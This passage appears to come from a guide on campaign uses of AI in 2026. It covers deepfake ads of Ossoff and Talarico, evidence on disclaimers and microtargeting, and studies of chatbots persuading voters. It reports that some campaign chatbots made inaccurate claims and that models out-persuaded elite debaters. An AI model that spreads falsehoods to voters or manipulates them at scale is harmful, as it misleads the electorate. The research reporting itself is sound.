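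Collins defended the ad by telling Axios that "our team is doing it just like the White House." His spokesperson told Reuters that the campaign would embrace new tactics to get past "lopsided legacy media coverage" (*AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, 2026). Neither answer addresses the complaint that the ad's quotation is fake. It is fake whether or not the White House does the same thing, and a candidate who distrusts reporters can bypass them with an accurate ad.

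A senator might well announce how he had voted, and the ad moves from that believable sentence to the absurd farm line in the same face and voice. A better defence would be that the farm line is an obvious joke, since no senator would say it, but even if that is true, it would not cover the line about the vote. Ossoff's campaign called the ad deceptive and days later told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would not use deepfakes to invent opponents' words or actions.

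### The Cornyn campaign's parody of Ken Paxton

Two Republicans had a more cartoonish exchange in the Texas Senate primary. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, ran an ad in which an AI-generated John Cornyn, the incumbent senator, danced happily with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Paxton justified the ad by saying Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner". Small text at the end labeled the AI footage as satire.

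Caldwell's *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns* (2026) describes a music video that Cornyn's campaign made, set to a parody of the B-52s' "Love Shack", in which an animated Paxton engages in corruption and cheats on his wife. Reuters describes a Cornyn ad, possibly the same one, in which Paxton drives a convertible with women labelled "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2".

The campaign declined to comment to Caldwell on its use of AI, didn't respond to Reuters, and offered no public defence. It could have argued, correctly, that nobody would mistake an animated music video for a recording of Paxton.

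The video still makes claims about Paxton, and a campaign should check them as it would the claims in any other ad. He has long faced allegations of infidelity. The Texas House impeached him over corruption allegations in 2023, but the state Senate acquitted him, so a cartoon that presents the corruption as established fact overstates the record.

The B-52s called the video "tasteless and illegal" and demanded that the campaign stop using their song, "Love Shack". In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court distinguished parody, which comments on the work it borrows, from satire, which uses a work to mock something else and has a weaker claim to borrow it. The campaign's version is about Ken Paxton and comments little on the original song, so it is probably closer to satire. Campaigns often assume that parody protects them from complaints like the band's, so an assistant that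 writes new lyrics to a famous tune should mention this distinction or suggest an original tune.

### James Talarico and his old posts

In March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, released an 85-second video in which a realistic AI copy of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee in Texas, appears to read his old social media posts to the camera. Dale describes the video in detail in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*. The posts are real. Most are from 2021 and concern race, religion and transgender issues. In one, Talarico called radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat.

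Between posts, the AI-generated Talarico praises them, saying "oh, this one is so touching" and "oh, I love this one too". Dale found no evidence that the real Talarico ever said either.

A narrator calls the video a "dramatic reading" at the start and end. The words "AI GENERATED" appear in a bottom corner for nearly the whole video, but for more than a minute they are tiny and faint. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who specialises in detecting digital fakes, told Dale that he didn't notice the words when he first watched the video.

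A person familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that "these are Talarico's real words" and that the committee had only visualised them with a modern tool. That is a reasonable defence of the posts, but it doesn't cover the added remarks, and the person had no comment on those. The committee's spokeswoman said Democrats were panicking at hearing Talarico's own words.

### Parody, re-enactment and fabrication

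These ads mix three techniques that raise different problems. A parody shows a scene that viewers won't mistake for real. A re-enactment puts someone's real words into synthetic footage. A fabrication shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't, in a form that viewers could believe.

An assistant can help with parody if the claim behind the joke is accurate. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) gives an example where it isn't. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, showed Talarico in a dress, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" about changing the gender of "all your offspring". Nobody will think he recorded the song, but viewers could easily conclude that he supports sex-change surgery for children, which he has said he opposes.

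Another of the group's videos shows Talarico rolling out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" at the border while armed men cheer. He had actually said that the border should have a giant welcome mat "and a lock on the door". Leaving out the lock changes the meaning of the rest, so the message would be misleading even as plain text.

Re-enactment is more defensible, because voters are entitled to know what a candidate has written. But a performance adds information that a post doesn't contain. The synthetic Talarico reads the posts proudly, as if he had chosen to repeat them in 2026. Candidates' views can change. The NRSC made a similar video about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, who says he regrets his old posts and has "transformed over time". A video of him smiling as he read them today would contradict that. The committee's video instead showed him typing at a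 laptop, which at least suggests the moment he wrote them.

A campaign that wants voters to see the posts can show screenshots of them with their dates while an ordinary narrator reads them aloud. An assistant should suggest this first. The result is somewhat less dramatic, but viewers will know who said what and when.

The Ossoff ad is a fabrication, and the Talarico video is a re-enactment with invented remarks added. An assistant should refuse to write those remarks even if it helps with the rest of the video, since their purpose is to make viewers think worse of Talarico for something he didn't say.

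AI footage of a real person isn't always a problem. In 2026, Bobby Rush, a former congressman whose throat cancer had damaged his voice, endorsed Jesse Jackson Jr. in an ad for an Illinois primary. Caldwell reports that Rush began the ad in his own voice, told viewers he had asked the producers to use AI, and then continued in an AI-altered voice. This was acceptable because Rush chose the words and viewers knew his voice had been altered.

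### Whether labels correct false impressions

Only 27% of the 220 ads in the Wesleyan count had a disclaimer, although campaigns that use deepfakes often cite disclaimers in their defense. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers.

Even a prominent warning that a video is fake only partly removes its influence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky ran three online experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. Many who read and believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging whether the person was guilty.

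The people in those videos weren't well-known politicians, and voters who already have an opinion of a candidate may be harder to influence. But the warnings were much easier to notice than the faint text in the Talarico video. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue professor who studies political deepfakes, told Reuters that other research also suggests disclaimers don't stop false ads from persuading people.

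General warnings about deepfakes also have a drawback. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that people told about deepfakes became more likely to dismiss real political videos as fake. This would benefit candidates with something real to hide.

Viewers also can't tell from a label such as "AI GENERATED" which parts of a video are true. Someone who notices it in the Talarico video may conclude that he never wrote the posts, while someone else may believe that he both wrote the posts and made the invented remarks. Captions on each line would be more useful, with the date under every real post and "he did not say this" under every invented remark. Few campaigns would agree to the second caption, which is a good sign that they should leave the invented remarks out.

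Fake audio and text deserve concern as well as fake video. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed about 5,700 Americans invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake video believed it, and audio and text headlines fooled people about as often. The experiment used 2020 technology, so today's videos may be more convincing. Still, an assistant that refuses to script a fake Ossoff video should also refuse to put the farm quotation in an email.

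### Whether fakes hurt the campaign that uses them

In an AAPC Foundation survey that Greenwood describes, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. 84% objected to an AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate, although some of them might make an exception for someone like Rush.

Disapproval in a survey doesn't always lose a candidate votes. Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested this in 2024 by showing roughly 1,000 people ads from fictional candidates, with or without the AI labels that some states require. The labels lowered people's opinion of the candidate behind the ad. Labels on attack ads hurt the attacker but not the target.

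Attacks tend to hurt the attacker even without a label, but the New York team compared labelled ads with unlabelled ones, so the harm it found from the label is additional. A 2007 review of 111 studies by Richard Lau, Lee Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner found that negative campaigning often lowers opinions of the candidate who attacks, and found little evidence that it wins votes overall.

Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke found a much smaller penalty for real parties in *Deceptive Uses of Artificial Intelligence in Elections Strengthen Support for AI Ban* (2024), which combined a survey and two experiments, covering 7,635 Americans in all. People objected strongly to deceptive uses of AI. Learning about these uses increased support for stopping AI development but did not substantially lower people's opinion of the party responsible.

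The two results are probably compatible. People know a fictional candidate only from the ad, so the label influences them strongly, whereas most Americans already have firm views of both parties. If so, backlash is a bigger danger for a little-known challenger, like the one in the bus example, than for a national party committee. Primaries may also be riskier than general elections, since voters can punish a candidate without helping the other party.

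The 2026 campaign hasn't settled whether deepfakes backfire on their sponsors. Some Republican operatives warned Axios that deepfakes could make voters see their sponsors as dishonest. The NRSC, according to Dale, saw little downside, because even outraged coverage draws attention to the message. Talarico tried to create a backlash with an ad in which he walks past televisions showing the fakes and says that "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". The election result can't show whether that worked, because too much else affects a Senate race.

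The New York experiment suggests that campaigns have a reason not to label their ads. The label reduces support for the sponsor, and a dishonest sponsor avoids that loss unless somebody exposes the fake. The AAPC already regards a disclaimer as insufficient for a deepfake that is meant to mislead, and the evidence supports an assistant taking the same view. The assistant should decline to invent the farm quotation even for a campaign that promises a label.

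## Choosing which voters get which message

Once a campaign has an accurate message, it still has to decide who should get it and whether they should all get the same version. Gahn and Kruschinski (2026), in *Targeting and/or tailoring⁈*, call the first decision targeting and the second tailoring. For example, a campaign is targeting if it texts a message about an insulin vote only to people over 55, and tailoring if it writes one version for retirees and another for parents of diabetic children. People use "microtargeting" to mean either or both, which causes a lot of confusion about whether it works.

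*Who Do Parties Target?* examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 113 national elections between 2020 and 2022 and found that digital targeting had become almost universal.

### From the voter file to the phone

In the United States, targeting starts with the voter file, the list of registered voters that each state keeps. It holds names, addresses and voting histories, and in some states party registration. Vendors add phone numbers and commercial data, such as what people buy. One vendor, Resonate, says it has about 250 million profiles of real people, stripped of identifying details, with tens of thousands of data points attached. Dutch parties have worked with less data. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* describes a foundation, hired by more than 70 parties, that combined polls with municipal data to find where the parties' supporters lived.

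The campaign then surveys perhaps 1,500 voters and fits a statistical model that relates their answers to the information in the file. The model gives every other voter a support score from 0 to 100. If the scores are accurate, about 60 of every 100 people who score 60 support the challenger, but the campaign can't tell which 60. A turnout score works the same way and is usually more reliable, because the file records who voted.

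Staff use the two scores to pick mobilisation targets (high support, low turnout) and persuasion targets (middling support, high turnout). Writers draft several messages for the persuasion targets. The campaign tests each message by showing it to a random set of survey respondents and comparing their answers with those of people who saw no message.

Campaigns often run experiments to test their ads. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 of these tests from 2018 and 2020. They covered 617 ads and over 500,000 respondents, an average of about four ads and 3,400 people per test. The average ad shifted vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018 races, 1.2 in 2020 races below the presidential level and 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. Respondents answered immediately after watching, so the lasting effects are probably smaller.

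Campaign texts go to the numbers on a list, but with online ads the campaign sets only the eligible audience, and the platform's software chooses who in it sees the ad. *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) examined more than 80,000 ads from Germany's 2021 election and found large differences between the audiences that parties targeted and those they reached. The software also favoured populist parties' ads.

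Language models mainly change how campaigns write messages, since they can produce a version for every group, or every voter, for almost nothing. They can also turn canvassers' notes, such as "mother on insulin, worried about cost", into data for the model that scores voters. The scores still mostly come from older statistical methods. A staffer could instead ask a chatbot which voters look persuadable, though OpenAI's rules forbid this, and the campaign would need to check the answers against voters whose views it already knows. AI also doesn't correct wrong phone numbers or make surveying real people much cheaper.

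### Whether tailoring persuades more people

The best evidence for tailoring comes from a 2022 experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues, described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. First, over 23,000 people saw either no ad or one of many video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income. A machine learning model used their responses to predict which ad would work best on each kind of person. Then about 5,000 new people each saw the ad the model chose for them, the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, or no ad.

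Matching ads to a single trait, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad, and using up to four traits gained nothing further. The advantage depended heavily on the issue. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the matched ads on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad, so they must have done much less well on basic income. The advantage was smaller still in a second experiment, which tested choosing the issue to raise with each person.

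When a language model writes a message for each person without any testing, the gain from tailoring seems to disappear. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts collected up to ten facts, such as age, religion and party, about each of 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a 200-word argument on one of four issues. The generic version raised support by 6.2 points on average, the version tailored to the reader by 4.8, and a version tailored to someone with different traits by 3.1. The gap between the first two could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about the reader worked no better than giving it one.

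*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments in May 2024, each with about 1,800 people. GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on politics in the classroom, using a generic message, a tailored one or a six-turn conversation. Most versions moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points but could have missed one of 1 point, so they mostly rule out large gains. An extra point on top of 3 would still be useful to a campaign.

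Two other teams found that personalised messages did better. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) matched ads to one personality trait, openness to experience, using models to rewrite real Facebook ads in two styles. In an example from Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*, an appeal for global access to vaccines became "Experience the extraordinary" for open people and "Take the traditional approach" for less open people. In three of the four studies, people rated ads closer to their personality as more persuasive. In the other, which used GPT-3, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

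The team estimated that matching would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But it counted people as persuaded if they rated an ad above the middle of a five-point scale, which is much less than changing their vote. Stafford replotted the data in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* and found that the differences between ads were far larger than the gain from matching. If so, a campaign would do better to find a stronger ad and show it to everyone.

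In seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, Matz, Teeny, Vaid and colleagues (2024) also found that personalised ChatGPT messages were more persuasive than non-personalised ones. Some of the messages were political appeals about climate change, and others advertised consumer products.

All of these models are now old. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) used GPT-4.5 to write charity appeals and let participants divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. In the first of two experiments, appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse. In the second, personalised appeals had an advantage. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for five days. How close participants felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mostly with repeated use, whether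 or not it had information about them.

Neither study was about politics, and the large 2025 experiment in *Science* on AI and political opinions found only a small gain from personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still described the evidence as mixed. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts said they expected later experiments to find advantages that theirs had missed. That may well happen with the models of late 2026, but one reason for doubt is that recent models still exaggerate the differences between groups when they simulate voters. A message that a model writes for "a Republican woman of 60" may therefore suit a stereotype better than the woman who receives it.

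### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference is probably how the researchers matched messages to people. Tappin's team measured which ads worked on whom, whereas GPT-4 had to guess. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what groups believe, or treated everyone in a group as alike. They also suggest that the best argument on an issue may have little to do with who reads it.

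Simchon's team compared well-matched ads with poorly matched ones, so part of the difference may come from bad matches putting people off. On support for NATO, GPT-4's tailored messages moved opinion by 5.6 points when it had the right facts about the reader and 1.0 when it had the wrong ones, while the generic message moved it by 8.4. Participants in these experiments described themselves, but a campaign has to rely on a voter file with mistakes in it. If the file were wrong about one person in five, the average gain from GPT-4's tailored messages would fall from 4.8 points to about 4.5, further below the generic message's 6.2.

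Voters may also differ too little in how they respond to ads for targeting to help much. Coppock and two colleagues (2020) ran 59 experiments on political ads and found small effects that varied little from viewer to viewer. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) trained a model to allocate five anti-Biden ads during the 2020 presidential race and found effects only among people not aligned with a party.

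Campaigns may gain more from choosing whom to contact than from choosing what to tell them. Working America, a labour organisation, ran early field experiments to learn which voters its canvassers could persuade, then concentrated on similar people. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition. This result comes from one organisation that talked to people in person, but the gain is larger than any in the tailoring experiments.

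### What tailoring would be worth to the challenger

Suppose the challenger sends the best single version of the insulin message to all 6,000 undecided voters. If it wins one vote per 100 recipients, which is between the two average effects from 2020 in Hewitt's archive, he gains 60 votes.

To find the best version, he runs a typical test with 3,400 respondents. At the $3 each that Argyle and colleagues paid theirs, the test costs $10,200, roughly what he has set aside for a poll. Matching versions to voters as Tappin's team did requires about 11,500 respondents (half of their 23,000, since they tested two issues) and costs $34,500. If commercial data cost another 25 cents per voter, that adds $1,500. The table compares each kind of tailoring with sending everyone a single message.

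| Method | Votes gained | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| One message for everyone | 60 | None |
| Versions matched to voters by testing, 70% better | 102 | $25,800 |
| AI-written version for each voter, no better, as in Argyle and colleagues | 60 | $1,500 |
| AI-written version for each voter, 22% worse, as in Hackenburg and Margetts | 47 | $1,500 |

At best, tailoring the message to different voters would gain 42 votes at $614 each, or about $25,800 in total. The campaign has only $15,000 in reserve, and the visits and letters in its plan cost about $333 a vote, so it should send every voter the same message.

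Each extra vote would cost a statewide candidate with 600,000 undecided voters less than it would in a smaller race, because the test costs the same however many people receive the resulting message. The candidate would gain 4,200 extra votes for an extra $174,300, or about $42 a vote. If one trait works as well as several, a campaign can use age or party from the voter file and skip the commercial data, which lowers the cost to about $6 a vote.

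Tests for tailoring need many people because they have to measure differences between groups. Measuring the difference between how two equal-sized groups respond takes four times as many people as measuring the overall effect with the same precision. If that difference is half as large as the overall effect, detecting it with the same confidence takes 16 times as many people.

All these figures come from surveys that paid people for their attention. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact has an average effect of zero on candidate choice in general elections. If that holds in this district, the challenger's whole persuasion plan is likely to fail, and a 70% improvement won't help because there is no effect to increase. A little-known candidate for the state legislature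 may find it easier to persuade people than a presidential nominee would, but he shouldn't count on it.

### Objections that don't depend on votes

A campaign can wrong people by targeting them even if it gains nothing, just as reading a neighbour's diary wrongs her even if the diary is dull.

People give the state their address to vote and let shops record their purchases in exchange for discounts, but few expect a campaign to combine the two. Simchon's team had participants' consent to assess their personalities, but Scientific American points out that campaigns are unlikely to ask for it. The combined file can also do harm before the campaign sends any messages, because a volunteer can use it to look up an ex-wife, or a hacker can copy it.

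A campaign can learn things from this data that a voter has told nobody. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 327 studies that concluded personal data can reliably reveal many characteristics, including sexual orientation. Suppose the challenger's vendor uses shopping records to guess which of the 6,000 undecided voters have diabetes, and 600 of them do. The vendor's model correctly flags 80% of those 600, or 480 people, but also flags 10% of the other 5,400, or 540 people, so more than half of the 1,020 people on the list don't have diabetes. The correct guesses may do more damage than the mistakes, since a text that begins "As someone who depends on insulin" could reveal the condition to whoever picks up the phone.

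Some campaigns pick people because they are easy to influence, as with the break-in message. This would be wrong even if nobody fell for the message. Warning people may not protect them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which pop-ups warned people about ads tailored to their personality. The tailored ads kept their persuasive advantage despite the warnings.

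Tailoring also makes it easier to make contradictory promises. The candidate who promised homeowners a tax cut and parents a new school presumably knew the promises conflicted, but a language model can create the same contradiction by accident. If a campaign asks for a version that will appeal to each of 20 groups, the model may well offer each group what it wants. Before sending anything, the campaign should list every promise from every version and check whether the candidate could read the whole list out at a public meeting. A model can compile the list, but the candidate has to decide whether he can keep the promises.

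Opponents can't answer messages they never see. Google and Meta keep public archives of political ads, but nobody keeps one for texts. *Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which campaigns have reason to target the opponent's groups, and links this to negative campaigning and turnout. Those are the messages an opponent most needs to see. BMZ Digital (2024) argues that microtargeting may have stronger effects in lower-income countries, partly because fewer people have digital skills and political violence is more common. A false rumour that reaches only one side of an ethnic conflict could get people killed before the other side hears of it.

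### The case for targeting

Voters have limited time, and a message about rent control is more useful to a tenant than to a farm owner. Baiocco (2021), writing for the Institute for Free Speech, an American group that opposes limits on political speech, argues that targeted ads contain more about policy than ads that just try to grab attention, and that targeting helps new movements find sympathisers cheaply. The second argument is convincing for simple targeting, since a small group can't afford to advertise to a whole state. It is less convincing for tailoring, which in the worked example paid off only for a campaign large enough to spread the cost of the tests.

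Targeting also helps campaigns write to people in their own language. If the challenger sends the insulin message in Spanish to voters who asked for Spanish ballots, he gives them information they might otherwise miss. Guessing people's language from their surnames is worse, because many people named Garcia speak only English and may resent the assumption. The translation should contain the same claims and promises as the English version, and someone who reads both languages should check it.

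Campaigns have always tailored some of their messages to particular voters. Druckman, in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, calls targeting an age-old technique, and nobody objects when a candidate discusses crop prices with farmers and bus fares with students. Campaigns therefore don't have to give every voter the same speech, but this history doesn't justify everything they can do now. The candidate speaking to farmers knew only their occupation, and a reporter could come and listen. A campaign today may know what medicine one farmer takes, and may send him a text that nobody else gets.

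### Which kinds of targeting are objectionable

The objections about privacy, sensitive traits and weaknesses depend on how the campaign selects people.

| How the campaign selects people | Privacy | Sensitive traits | Exploits a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age or neighbourhood, from the voter file | Weak objection | No | No |
| Party registration and past voting | Some objection | Political views, but from an official record | No |
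| A language or issue the voter chose | No | Only if the voter disclosed one | No |
| Shopping or browsing records | Strong objection | Often | Depends on the trait |
| A guess about health, religion or sexuality | Strong objection | Yes | Sometimes |
| Anxiety, loneliness or confusion | Strong objection | Often | Yes |

The other two objections can apply to any row, because they depend on what the messages promise and who can see them. Even a campaign that selects people only by neighbourhood can send them contradictory promises. A campaign can largely answer both objections by keeping its promises consistent and posting every version on its website, with a description of the group that received it. Even with 200 versions, this would take a staffer an afternoon. A campaign that refuses may just want to keep its strategy from a rival. That is a fair reason to delay publication by a week,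 but a weak reason never to publish.

Publishing wouldn't make the lower rows acceptable. If the challenger posted the diabetes text along with "sent to people whose shopping suggests they have diabetes", everyone could see what he had done, but the people on the list would still have good reason to be angry. He can instead text everyone over 55 and invite anyone worried about drug prices to sign up for more. That would reach most of the same people without guessing about anyone's health, though he would spend some of the money on texting people who don't care about insulin.

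The voter file also raises a problem unrelated to sensitive data. Campaigns save money by ignoring people with low turnout scores, who are often young or poor. Because no campaign contacts them, these people have less reason to vote, and their scores stay low. Fixing this would be expensive for any single campaign, and it is unreasonable to expect the challenger, who is 540 votes short, to try.

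## Putting an AI in conversation with voters

Some voters reply to campaign texts. Until recently, campaigns needed volunteers to answer each reply, but several companies now sell AI chatbots that do it.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who challenged the Republican congressman Riley Moore in West Virginia in 2026, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI". He had drafted a proposal to block data centers that local people didn't want. He called using AI chatbots to text voters probably his campaign's most complicated decision, but the campaign did it because he wanted people to feel "seen and listened to". Whether a chatbot can make voters feel that way depends partly on whether anyone at the campaign reads their replies.

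### From approved material to recorded replies

The campaign first gives the vendor its approved material, such as the candidate's biography, positions and event dates. The vendor supplies this to a large language model, with instructions on how to talk to voters. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a Republican strategist says that a person usually writes the first text and the AI takes over when somebody replies.

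Convos, a start-up that works mainly this way, tells campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, says its chatbot answers within 30 seconds in any language. He told Deseret News (2026) that Convos also tells the campaign which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most.

Another product, IONCandidate, answers in the candidate's voice. Mitchell (2026) reports in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* that it builds a persona from the candidate's platform, voting record and approved messages, and passes sensitive or complex exchanges to staff. Subtext (2026), one of the two companies behind it, promises that campaigns will never lose a donation because they replied too slowly.

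Campaigns tried AI conversations by phone first. In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI caller named Ashley to phone likely primary voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Ashley told voters it was an AI and was recording the call. When it couldn't answer a question, it offered to have a person get in touch, and staff could read the transcripts. Daniels's spokesman told iNFOnews that some people talked to Ashley at length, but many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's chatbot. Two months later the FCC ruled that AI-voiced calls to mobile phones need prior consent, a rule that doesn't cover texts.

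The largest reported use of AI texting was in Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that, according to the group, over 10,000 responded. That is a reply rate of about 0.9%. Deseret News gives the same figure for "conversations", so a conversation may be a single reply.

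A rival vendor, Vector Political, claims better results, but its figures are hard to reconcile. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, told Javaid that 5 to 10% of people respond, and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is only about 1%. Both could be true if the firm texted each person several times, or if most of the responses were "stop", but a campaign should plan on 1%.

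Taylor won easily, but that doesn't show that the texts persuaded anyone.

### What happens when people do talk to an AI

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to chat with an AI and measure their opinions before and after. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then talked to one of 19 models that argued for a set position. The conversations covered 707 issue positions and averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

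GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points in conversation, and about 40% of that effect remained a month later. A single 200-word message moved opinion by 6.1 points. Argyle and colleagues' much smaller experiments had found no clear advantage for conversation.

The team then looked at what made some models more persuasive than others. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the reader's mind most, and sent only that reply. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of open-weight models, and it made a fairly small model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

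Prompting also made models more persuasive. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques popular with campaigners, appeals to the listener's own moral values and the sympathetic questioning known as deep canvassing, did worse than that basic instruction. Personalising the conversation added only 0.4 points, in line with the weak evidence for tailored messages.

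*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, 2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot changed people's support for candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects were around 10 points in Canada's and Poland's 2025 elections. They were probably smaller in the US because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, so conservative campaigns have particular reason to check their chatbots' claims.

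### Chatbots against ads, debaters and canvassers

A campaign also needs to know whether a chatbot persuades people better than the methods it already uses. The models of early 2025 did not, according to two experiments with 10,417 people in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of people making the same case.

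Newer models did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 19,145 people. In the first, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 points, while four models from mid-2025 raised it by an average of 20.3. The models raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, and a campaign ad raised it by 5.9. The ad's figure is adjusted from the earlier study, because a technical fault had shown participants a blank page instead of the video.

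The models in the first experiment never refused to persuade anyone. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive at 22.4 points and Grok 4 the least at 18.8, still well ahead of the video. Instructing the models to use facts didn't always help, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. The comparison with the video is uneven because the typical participant read 614 words from the chatbot and typed 68, which takes several minutes, while the video took a minute at most.

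*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuade. British participants discussed one of ten policy positions by text with either an AI or a human, while a control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

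| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. This didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

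The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and a 92-second delay, it only tied with the coached debaters. A campaign chatbot that texts two or three sentences at a time therefore loses most of that advantage. It may still be as persuasive as a coached debater, and a campaign can run thousands of copies at once.

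The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each. They had to type in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot would beat them on a doorstep. In a separate test, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

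Most of the change in opinion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. A campaign that talks to voters in January should expect little of the effect to remain in November.

### Getting people to act

Getting someone to agree is different from getting them to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults chatted with an AI for about seven minutes, either about one of eight real petitions or about a neutral topic. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Conversations about the petitions raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment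 and 19.7 in the other.

The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Of eight strategies, factual argument about the issue was among the best at changing views but the worst at getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause.

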